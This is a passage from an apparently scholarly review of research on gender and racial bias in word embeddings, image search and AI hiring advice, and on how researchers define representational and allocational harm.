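The balanced images raised the share of participants who chose the female applicant by about 25 percentage points, to well above half, so participants did not simply copy the proportions they had seen. Some may have guessed the study was about gender, since they answered the same question before and after seeing the images. In a later experiment with 128 people, participants chose women about 33 points more often after seeing mostly women than after seeing mostly men.

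These are large effects for a single viewing, but participants answered straight afterwards, and someone who has never heard of a peruker has little to go on except the images. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) used more familiar jobs, such as accountant and chef. Participants looked at six pictures from the image generator SDXL, then estimated what percentage of Americans in the job were men or White. On three of four questions, their estimates were more biased than those of people who had seen no pictures. Pictures from a more inclusive version of the generator reduced bias on all four. However, before estimating, participants had to answer questions about each person pictured, including their apparent race in at least one study, which draws more attention to such traits than ordinary browsing does.

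### Searching for images and searching for text

In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) compared gender bias in images and text for 2,986 occupations and social roles, such as "neighbour". They had people label the faces in the top 100 Google Images results for each. For the text, they calculated how much closer each word was to words for men than to words for women in the Google News word2vec embeddings.

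The image and text measures correlated at 0.5. On a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male), the average was 0.14 for images and 0.03 for text. For 685 occupations with official employment figures, the averages were 0.15 for images, 0 for text and 0.08 for the workforce.

The two scales have no common unit, which weakens the comparison. An image score of 1 means that every face was a man's. The researchers stretched the text scores to fill the same range, so the score of the most masculine word on the list, "guy", rose from 0.33 to 1. The images remained more gendered when they rescaled the scores in other ways. But Garg and colleagues found that the Google News vectors slightly exaggerate men's presence at work, while here the same vectors understate it. The comparison with the workforce therefore depends on how researchers set the neutral point.

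The experiment used Google searches and did not rely on vectors. Its 423 participants, a nationally representative sample of people in the United States, each carried out 22 searches. One group searched for images of occupations, another searched for descriptions of occupations in Google News, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples. After each search, participants rated the gender they associated with an occupation on a scale from −1 to 1. At the end they took an Implicit Association Test (IAT) on men and science. The table compares the strength of the ratings, regardless of which gender they favoured, and the IAT scores.

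| Groups compared | Difference in ratings | Difference in IAT score |
|---|---|---|
| Images and control | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Images and text | 0.06 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Text and control | 0.001 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) |

Images had a small effect on average, at 6 per cent of the distance from neutral to completely gendered, but ratings of some occupations shifted much more. For example, participants who had read about models rated the job −0.32, and those who had looked at pictures of models rated it −0.62.

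The null result for text matters most here because word embeddings are learned from text. A likely reason for it is that a news story can describe a job without revealing anyone's sex, while a photograph rarely can. The images that participants found were much more gendered than the descriptions, by 0.42 on the same scale. The estimated effect of text was 0.001, which is no evidence of an effect, but Guilbeault and colleagues could rule out only differences of 0.11 or more between the text and control groups. Text could therefore still have an effect as large as that of images, which was only 0.06.

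Participants took the IAT again three days later, and only the image group still showed more bias than the control group. The researchers call the IAT results suggestive because the scores varied more between their studies than the ratings did.

### Younger women and older men

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) examined whether the internet portrays women as younger than men in the follow-up, *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*. US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men. Yet in GPT-2 Large's vectors, occupations and roles more associated with men were also more associated with older people (a correlation of 0.87). The pattern also appeared in eight other models, including word2vec and GloVe.

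In the experiment, 459 people searched Google for images of either occupations or, in the control group, unrelated things, then estimated the average age of people in various occupations. Those who had uploaded a picture of a woman for an occupation gave estimates 5.46 years lower than those who had uploaded a picture of a man for the same occupation. Compared with the control group, estimates were 1.75 years lower after a woman's picture and 0.64 years higher after a man's.

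The 5.46-year gap overstates the effect of the pictures, because participants chose which picture to upload. Someone who already thought of dancers as young women may have been more likely to pick a photograph of one. The control group, which saw no pictures of the occupations, gave estimates 2.15 years lower for those they believed to be mostly female. Among people who had searched for the occupations, the gap between women and men was 0.84 years wider. That 0.84-year difference is a better estimate of the search's effect, though participants' choice of picture could still affect it.

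The evidence on hiring is weaker. Control participants recommended older recruits for occupations they associated with men (a correlation of 0.58 across 54 occupations). This correlation links two existing beliefs but does not show that pictures changed whom anyone would hire.

### Familiar stereotypes and the people they portray

Stereotypes that people already know may be harder to strengthen. In *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) first asked 80 people which everyday objects Americans associate with women or men. Only 13 of 80 objects, including handbags and trucks, were stereotyped according to more than half of the participants. Nobody chose keyboards, although earlier research had treated the mislabelling of keyboards in photographs of men as a stereotype.

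Wang and colleagues then showed 600 people a page of mistaken results from an imaginary photo search. For some participants the mistakes fitted a stereotype, such as pictures of women without ovens in a search for ovens. For others the mistakes contradicted the stereotype, showing men instead of women, or had nothing to do with stereotypes. Participants wrote labels and captions for other photographs and answered questions about their beliefs and attitudes. After correcting for the number of tests, the researchers found none of the significant differences they had predicted.

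They suggest that such effects build up too slowly to appear in one session. This is plausible, since one page of search results adds little to years of exposure to the same stereotype, but only a longer study could confirm it. The contrast with the unfamiliar jobs suggests that a single exposure can create an expectation more easily than strengthen an existing one.

Wang and colleagues also asked people to rate from 0 to 9 how harmful they personally found different mistakes. In a study of 100 people, women rated the stereotyped mistakes 1.06 points higher than neutral ones. Men's ratings differed by 0.18 points, which was not significant. A second study asked 300 people whether the mistakes made them feel upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed. The difference was 0.67 points for women and 0.33 for men.

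In the second study, mistakes that broke a stereotype bothered men 0.34 points more than mistakes that fitted one. Both sexes reacted more strongly to mistakes involving something worn, such as lipstick on a man, and men more so than women. Wang and colleagues suggest anxiety about masculinity or hostility towards transgender people as possible reasons, and argue that designers should not give all such reactions equal weight.

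These ratings are direct evidence that members of a group can find a stereotyped portrayal unpleasant, even when it does not measurably change anyone's beliefs. But asking people about harm prompts them to look for it, and the studies did not measure effects on confidence, performance or career choices. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which biased image results reduced people's sense of belonging.

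### Recruiters who receive biased advice

Human review is a common safeguard against biased hiring software, but it works only if reviewers resist bad advice. *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022) tested this by giving online workers eight real biographies and asking them to pick the four people in a given occupation, such as surgeons. Half of the people in each set of eight were women. Some workers decided alone, while others saw recommendations made by a neural network, by a simpler program that used only a list of the words in each biography, or at random.

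The table gives the share of qualified women picked minus the share of qualified men, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gap.

| Who decided | Paralegals | Surgeons | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers alone | 9* | −6 | 10* |
| Word-list program alone | 23* | −16* | 4 |
| Workers with word-list program | 15* | −16* | 7 |
| Neural network alone | 11* | −7* | 3 |
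| Workers with neural network | 3 | −3 | 2 |
| Workers with random advice | 7 | −13* | 3 |

Workers who saw the word-list program's advice favoured men as surgeons by as much as the program did. With the neural network's advice, none of the gaps was significant. Peng and colleagues conclude that some software passes on its bias to users while other software reduces users' bias. This is less certain given the last row of the table, where workers who received random advice had a gap of 13 points for surgeons. Random advice cannot favour men systematically, so part of the variation in the table may be chance.

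The evidence that people followed mistaken advice is firmer. When the word-list program was wrong, workers agreed with it 70 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the occupation, compared with 56 to 67 per cent for random advice. They saw the same screen in both cases. The word-list program did not use word vectors, so biased advice can influence people even without embeddings.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested 528 people for racial bias in hiring, using 16 jobs from housekeeper to computer systems analyst. Participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates to interview, based on their résumés. Names and memberships, such as "Asian Student Union", indicated race, and earlier raters had judged the competing work histories to be of similar quality. Each participant compared White men with men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), in one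 round without advice and three with simulated AI recommendations.

Without advice, or with advice that favoured neither group, participants chose White and other candidates at similar rates. When the advice favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90 per cent of cases, whether the advice matched common stereotypes about race and status or reversed them. Neither hiring experience nor participants' own racial beliefs made a detectable difference. Completing an implicit association test before the task increased the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype by 13 per cent.

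The 90 per cent figure probably overstates how far recruiters would follow such advice in ordinary work. Because the candidates were equally good, participants lost nothing by accepting the recommendation. A recruiter who saw that the software had passed over a stronger applicant would have a reason to disagree. Wilson and colleagues describe earlier research as inconsistent on whether people amplify or reduce a program's bias.

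### From vectors to what people see

Participants in these experiments saw pictures, text or recommendations, not word vectors. To apply the results to word embeddings, researchers must also show that stereotypes in the vectors make a system's output more stereotyped than neutral vectors would.

*No Thoughts Just AI* comes closest to including this step. Wilson and colleagues set the rates for its moderately biased advice by following the procedure of Wilson and Caliskan's audit of embedding models. For high-status jobs, this advice favoured White over Black candidates 83.5 per cent of the time. But the audit showed that the rarity of names can reverse such preferences, so the advice may reflect more than stereotypes. The most extreme advice, which always favoured one group, did not come from any real model.

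The strength of the evidence that biased embeddings lead to biased output depends on the application. Experiments that changed only the embeddings support this link fairly well for document retrieval and for matching pronouns to occupations, but poorly for hate-speech detection. The image-search experiments cannot separate the influence of embeddings from that of the photographs available online.

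Even where biased vectors do skew the output people see, the effect on people could be small. Vlasceanu and Amodio changed the share of men in the images by 40 percentage points, and hiring choices moved by about 25 points. If choices changed in proportion, vectors that raised the share of men by 4 points would move choices by about 2.5 points, and perhaps by less for familiar jobs. A direct test would give people search engines that differed only in their embeddings, then measure their beliefs after weeks of use.

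## Which harms the literature identifies

In one experiment, stereotyped search results had no measurable effect on people's beliefs, yet women rated them as more harmful than neutral mistakes. Whether such results are harmful therefore depends on how harm is defined. Researchers have been classifying the possible harms of language software since 2017, but they still disagree about what makes a portrayal harmful.

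### Allocational and representational harm

*The Problem with Bias*, a 2017 conference paper by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach, distinguished allocational harm from representational harm. Crawford, a Microsoft researcher, presented the distinction that year in a keynote to machine-learning researchers, and Gizmodo reported her examples. A bank's software would do allocational harm if it kept refusing mortgages to women. Google Photos did representational harm when it labelled Black people as gorillas, whether or not anyone lost money or an opportunity.

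One system can both cost people opportunities and harm how others see their group. Crawford cited a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney, who found that searches for names typical of Black people brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. These advertisements link Black people with crime, and an employer who sees one when looking up an applicant may turn that person down. Crawford regarded the link as harmful even outside hiring, because it affects how people see Black people.

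Later work divides the harms into narrower categories. The definitions below follow *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) and *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025).

| Harm | Meaning | Example from word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Treating a group's members as alike in some trait and different from other people | Men's names lie closer to career words, women's names to family words |
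| Demeaning | Portraying a group as inferior, deviant or less than human | In vectors for the *New York Times* of 1986, "bestiality" was among the words nearest to LGBTQ terms |
| Erasure | Leaving a group out or failing to recognise that it exists | The vector for the pronoun "xe" has no visible connection with people |
| Misrepresenting the population | Showing groups in the wrong proportions | GloVe vectors linked 20 per cent of occupations with White women, compared with 37 per cent in US workforce data |
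| Unequal quality of service | Working less well for some groups | A program that matches pronouns with people cannot place "xe" |

Corvi and colleagues illustrate the first three rows with sentences about sexuality. "Gay men are not very masculine" is a stereotype because it treats gay men as alike, sets them apart from straight men, and implies that a real gay man lacks masculinity. "Obviously bisexuals are messed up" demeans bisexual people without suggesting how a real bisexual person behaves. "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing" erases bisexual people by denying that bisexuality exists.

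To say that a system misrepresents a population, researchers need a correct proportion to compare it with, and there may be several candidates. In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) criticise a study of how often a language model completed "I am from" with the name of each country. The study compared these frequencies with each country's share of the world's English speakers. Liu and colleagues ask why the model should match that share rather than, for example, each country's share of the model's users. The comparison in the table has the same weakness, because the workforce figures are American, while people in many countries wrote the web text used to train those vectors.

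Researchers also disagree about how to classify the harm when a system works badly for some people. Blodgett and colleagues count it as representational harm, as does the survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023). Corvi and colleagues put it closer to allocational harm, because those people get less of something useful. Their classification suits word vectors better, because someone whose name or pronoun a program cannot process may lose access to a service even if nobody sees their group portrayed badly.

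*Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) proposes a further type, aspirational harm, which narrows the futures people can imagine for themselves. For example, a girl who only reads about male engineers may never think of becoming an engineer, even if no employer has treated her unfairly.

### Pronouns other than "he" and "she"

Many non-binary people, who do not identify as simply male or female, use singular "they" or newer pronouns such as "xe" and "ze". Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues counted these words in English Wikipedia and looked up their nearest neighbours in GloVe vectors trained on it (*Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, 2021).

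| Pronoun | Occurrences | Nearest words |
|---|---|---|
| he | 15 million | his, man, himself, went, him |
| she | 4.8 million | her, woman, herself, hers, life |
| they | 4.9 million | their, them, but, while, being |
| xe | 4,500 | xa, gtx, xf, tl, py |
| ze | 7,400 | ya, gan, zo, lvovic, kan |

The vectors for "xe" and "ze" are useless mainly because "xe" in Wikipedia is mostly the name of an organisation and "ze" is mostly a Polish word. The low counts are only part of the explanation, since a few thousand occurrences are well above the usual cut-off for giving a word a vector. "They" is common, but it usually refers to several people.

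In the same study, "nurse" had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with "woman", 0.62 with "man" and 0.13 with "nonbinary". For "doctor", the figures were 0.79, 0.81 and 0.04. The usual tests of gender bias compare only women and men, so a method that made "nurse" equally close to "woman" and "man" would pass them and leave "nonbinary" as far away as before.

Dev and colleagues also found demeaning associations. The words nearest to "man" included "good" and "great", while those nearest to "transman" included "dishonest" and "careless". On a WEAT with pleasant and unpleasant words, terms such as "male" and "female" differed from terms such as "genderqueer" by a score of 0.92.

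The rarity of these words may explain part of this, as it may for African American names. "Transman" had cosines close to zero with all four occupations that Dev and colleagues list, as one would expect of a vector learned from very little text. If the vector is mostly noise, more text about trans people should improve it, but if the existing text is hostile, adding more like it would not.

BERT, a contextual model, also predicted gender-neutral pronouns less accurately than "he" and "she". Dev and colleagues gave it sentences that contained a person's possessive pronoun and hid the next pronoun. BERT correctly predicted "he" after "his" 86 per cent of the time and "she" after "her" 79 per cent, but "they" after "their" only 52 per cent. It never predicted "xe" or "ze", which were not in its vocabulary.

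Researchers surveyed 19 non-binary people who were familiar with AI about the harms that worried them. For each of three language tasks, more than 84 per cent could think of a bad outcome. A common concern was misgendering, or referring to someone with a word for the wrong gender. Respondents also described allocational harms, such as a program undercounting a researcher's citations because it does not recognise the pronoun "xe". The survey recorded what respondents considered possible and did not measure how often these harms occur. The sample was also small, and 17 of the 19 respondents were white.

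The best chat models now handle newer pronouns such as "thon" well. In an earlier test, researchers told models which pronouns a person uses and asked them to fill a gap in a sentence. The models were right 31 per cent of the time for "they" and 8 per cent for newer pronouns. Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Do They Understand Them?*, repeated the test with five later models. GPT-4o was right at least 95 per cent of the time for each of eight newer pronouns. Qwen-Turbo, a smaller model, scored 89 per cent for "he" and "she" but only 49 per cent for "thon".

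*Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) reports worse results, with most models tending to replace newer pronouns with "he" or "she", but its tests include models as old as GPT-2. Software that still uses old static vectors does not benefit from improvements in chat models.

### What 146 papers set out to measure

Blodgett and colleagues reviewed every paper they could find on social bias in software that processes written language, up to May 2020. Of the 146 papers, 54 concerned embeddings, more than any other topic. For each paper, the reviewers compared the harms cited as motivation with the harms the techniques were meant to measure or reduce. A paper could fall into more than one category of harm.

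| Category | Papers with this motive | Papers with a technique for it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocational harm | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harm | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations between a system's behaviour and a group's language | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |
| Surveys and frameworks | 20 | 20 |

Thirty papers named allocational harm as a motive, but only four offered a technique for measuring or reducing it. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to measure a stereotype but also cite a distant effect they had not measured, usually on CV filtering. Blodgett and colleagues give Bolukbasi and colleagues' warning about biases in "real-world systems" as an example. They also criticise Brunet and colleagues for mentioning "problematic biases" in translation and hiring software without explaining what these would be or whom they would harm.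 They found no apparent ethical concern in 32 per cent of the papers, often only a concern that bias makes a system less accurate.

The survey shows that researchers had assumed a link between stereotyped vectors and unfair decisions more often than they had tested it. It does not rule out such a link, and most of the audits of CV screening came later. Researchers now have methods for studying unfair allocation. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a catalogue of measures for AI systems of all kinds, lists 198 for allocational harm and 104 for representational harm. Vague motives remain a problem. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025) argues that papers in its field still often fail to explain how a bias could hurt anyone.

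### The argument from power

Blodgett and colleagues argue that stereotyped portrayals are harmful in themselves, even if they never lead to someone losing or being denied a job, because language helps to maintain social hierarchies.

Labels contribute to these harms. When people call an immigrant "illegal", they mark that person as part of a group and give the group a social rank, and stereotypes can then attach to the label. Portrayals can also make a low rank seem deserved. Blodgett and colleagues cite Patricia Hill Collins, who argued that stereotypes of Black women in literature, news and television serve to justify Black women's continued oppression. Blodgett and colleagues also take the long disputes over what to call various groups as evidence that the words matter.

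Some groups also have the power to decide which usage counts as normal. African American English has its own consistent grammar, but many people regard it as bad English and its speakers as less capable. This harms them at school, when they look for housing, and in court, where listeners misunderstand or disbelieve their testimony. Programmers repeat the judgement when they describe text written in African American English as "noisy" and try to convert it to standard English.

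Blodgett and colleagues retell an anecdote from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin about an Apple employee who worked on speech recognition for Australian, Singaporean and Indian English. When the employee asked about African American English, the boss replied that Apple products were for "the premium market". In Blodgett and colleagues' view, past discrimination had kept many speakers of the dialect out of that market, and the boss's decision then excluded them from the technology too.

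Technologists decide what counts as bias. Blodgett and colleagues point out that the usual remedies, such as new data or a better model, assume that a system should exist and leave its builders in charge of it. Devinney (2025), in *Power(ful) Associations*, gives an example from word vectors. In a figure in Bolukbasi and colleagues' paper, a horizontal line separates words whose gender the method would remove from words whose gender it would keep. Devinney asks why the line is there and whether everyone would draw it in the same place. Bolukbasi and colleagues admitted that the choice was partly subjective.

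Devinney also doubts that reversing a stereotype gets rid of it. One widely used test treats "soft" as the stereotyped way to complete "Girls tend to be more … than boys" and "determined" as the opposite. But calling girls determined can imply that they need determination because they lack boys' natural ability. Devinney adds that people apply the stereotype of softness mainly to white and East Asian women, and tend to portray Black women as strong or angry. This is a problem for methods that reduce bias by moving "she" closer to words such as "analyst". The new association may also be a stereotype, or the stereotype it is meant to correct may never have applied to some women.

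Blodgett and colleagues make three recommendations to researchers:

1. Draw on research outside computing about language and social hierarchy, and treat representational harm as harmful in its own right.
2. State which system behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why, and be open about the values behind that judgement.
3. Study how affected communities use language and experience these systems, and reconsider how power is divided between those communities and technologists.

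A fuller account of biased toxicity scores would explain that, besides suppressing speech, they can make African American English look worse to others and force its speakers to change how they write.

Researchers could follow the second recommendation even if they rejected the argument from power. That argument explains why the same bias in the vectors might matter more for one group than for another. But it relies partly on the factual claim that portrayals help keep groups subordinate, and experiments on people have so far found mixed effects. It also does not show how to estimate how much a particular set of vectors contributes. Consulting a community will not always settle what to change, because its members may disagree, as they do about reclaimed slurs.

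### What makes a portrayal harmful

Three more recent papers try to define representational harm, or one type of it, more precisely. Their differences are easiest to see in an example. Suppose a company trains word vectors in which "nurse" lies closer to "she" than to "he", but no user ever sees the vectors. Does this harm anyone?

By the account in Chien and Danks's *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* (2024), a biased embedding would not be a representational harm unless it affects what someone thinks or feels. They reviewed existing definitions and found that nearly all depend on observable behaviour, such as derogatory language or discrimination. In their view, such definitions rest on the assumption that people who encounter a negative association will come to believe it, and leave out people's ability to judge it for themselves. The definitions also leave unclear whether a system's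 output causes inequality or only reflects it.

Chien and Danks instead define representational harm as a change in a person's thoughts, feelings or emotions that could lead to harm. For example, if software wrongly rates someone as a credit risk but the bank still approves the loan, the applicant loses no money but may think less of themselves. Psychologists already have questionnaires for many such effects, including social anxiety and feelings of inadequacy. These are difficult to use here because researchers would have to question people before and after they used a system, perhaps for years, and separate its influence from everything else in their lives.

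Corvi and colleagues distinguish what a system does from the effects of doing it. They borrow from speech act theory, the philosopher J. L. Austin's account of how people do things by speaking. The words "Can you pass the salt?" make a request, which may cause someone to pass the salt. Similarly, a chatbot's sentence can be an act of stereotyping that has effects in the world.

Corvi and colleagues say that representational harm occurs when a system's output further entrenches a harmful social hierarchy, which gives some groups more power, status or opportunity than others. They argue that this entrenchment happens as soon as the system produces the output. They regard the changes of mind that Chien and Danks describe as further effects, which may come at once or later. The claim that entrenchment is immediate is hard to test, because nobody can easily observe entrenchment separately from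 the output. In practice, a researcher using this approach would classify sentences and infer the harm.

Corvi and colleagues hold that a system has no intentions, so its output gets its meaning from the people who hear or read it. The unseen vector would probably not count as harmful on this account either, because nobody reads its 300 numbers as a statement about nurses.

Their account may also miss some of the vector's effects on text. They class "Women are terrible at math" as a stereotype but "Sally is terrible at math" as a judgement about one individual, who may be bad at it. By the same reasoning, "The nurse finished her shift" describes one nurse. A chatbot that always wrote "her" in such sentences would give a one-sided picture of nursing, even though no single sentence was a stereotype. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that their account deals with particular acts and would need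 some adaptation to cover patterns across many outputs.

Liu and colleagues define only erasure, and they leave more of the decision to the investigator, who has to specify six things. The table applies all six to the vector for "nurse" and to one of their examples, a computer-written news summary saying that a man "died in an officer-involved shooting".

| What to specify | News summary | Vector for "nurse" |
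|---|---|---|
| Who or what disappears | The officers' part in the death | Men who are nurses |
| Where to look | The summary | The vector |
| What it should reflect | The original article | The corpus, or the real workforce |
| The past pattern it should not repeat | News reports that play down police violence | The belief that nursing is women's work |
| A better alternative | "Police officers shot and killed him" | A vector closer to words for men |
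| How it reduces emphasis | Wording that hides who fired | Greater distance from words for men |

Liu and colleagues mainly discuss output, but they also allow investigators to look for erasure in training data or in the way developers build a system. Their definition could therefore apply to a vector that no user sees. Whether such a vector erases anyone would depend mostly on what it should reflect. If the corpus rarely mentions male nurses, a vector faithful to it might erase them if it should reflect the workforce, but not if it should reflect the corpus. The choice matters even more for non-binary nurses, whom the corpus may hardly mention.

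Blodgett and colleagues' definition comes closest to counting the vector itself as a harm, since it covers any system that represents a group unfavourably or fails to recognise it. But their reasons concern language that people hear, read and repeat, and people do not encounter a stored vector in any of these ways. A vector computed from millions of documents also has no author who holds the views it reflects, unlike an insulting list of colleagues kept in a locked drawer, which arguably wrongs them without harming them.

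A biased word vector that no program uses is better described as a hazard than as a harm. *Measuring What Matters* similarly distinguishes between a system's attributes, the hazards they indicate and the harms that may follow. The vector can cause harm once a program uses it to make decisions. If CV-screening software ranked a male nurse lower because of the vector, he would suffer allocational harm, even if nobody ever saw or believed a stereotype.

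### Accurate records and true averages

Someone can accept all these types of harm and still see nothing wrong with a stereotyped vector. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) argues that "bias" and "harm" are separate concepts. It treats bias as only a leaning towards an opinion, and says nobody can remove every leaning from data. But the paper does not excuse all leanings, because they often come from people with social advantages and can hurt people without them.

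An accurate record of how people write is also useful. Word vectors from the 1986 *New York Times* are valuable to historians because they preserve the hostile associations of words for gay people, which debiasing would have removed. Chien and Danks make a similar point about lending. A system that links little education with higher credit risk may correctly describe the economy, and the information could help a government direct support to people who need it. If developers only removed the link, lenders might approve loans for people who then had no help repaying them.

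Some stereotyped associations are also true on average, as Caliskan and colleagues showed by comparing them with employment figures. Most nurses are women, for example, so a program translating a sentence about a nurse into English from a language that uses the same pronoun for women and men will be right more often if it chooses "she" over "he". Making the vector for "nurse" neutral would increase the program's errors, unless it could also use "they" or offer both translations.

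This defence works only for associations that facts can confirm, such as the one between women and nursing, which can be checked against census figures. No data could confirm that African American names are unpleasant. Garg and colleagues also detected associations in the Google News vectors that follow people's beliefs rather than the makeup of the workforce, and the defence does not cover these either.

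Even when the direction of an association is accurate, cosine similarity cannot distinguish between the claims it might reflect. "Most nurses are women" is a fact and allows for nurses who are not women, whereas Corvi and colleagues would call "nurses are women" and "nurses should be women" stereotyping.

A true average may also result from past unfairness. In the 2017 speech, Crawford asked whether people who want neutral systems want them to reflect the world as it is today and, if so, how they would account for years of discrimination. Chien and Danks answer that the proper comparison is with a morally acceptable state of affairs, not the present one. They consider a chatbot that describes computer scientists only as white or Asian men. If developers made its answers more varied, some men might become less likely to picture themselves in the job. Chien and Danks call that a real loss but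 argue that the men had no fair claim to the advantage, because it came from historical practice rather than their ability.

They want developers to consider that correcting a harmful portrayal can harm another group or restrict a company's freedom of expression, so they do not conclude that developers must always correct one. Developers therefore need to know how people will use the vectors. A historian would have good reason to leave the stereotypes in place, but a recruiter using the same file could not defend an unfair shortlist by saying that the vectors accurately recorded how people write.
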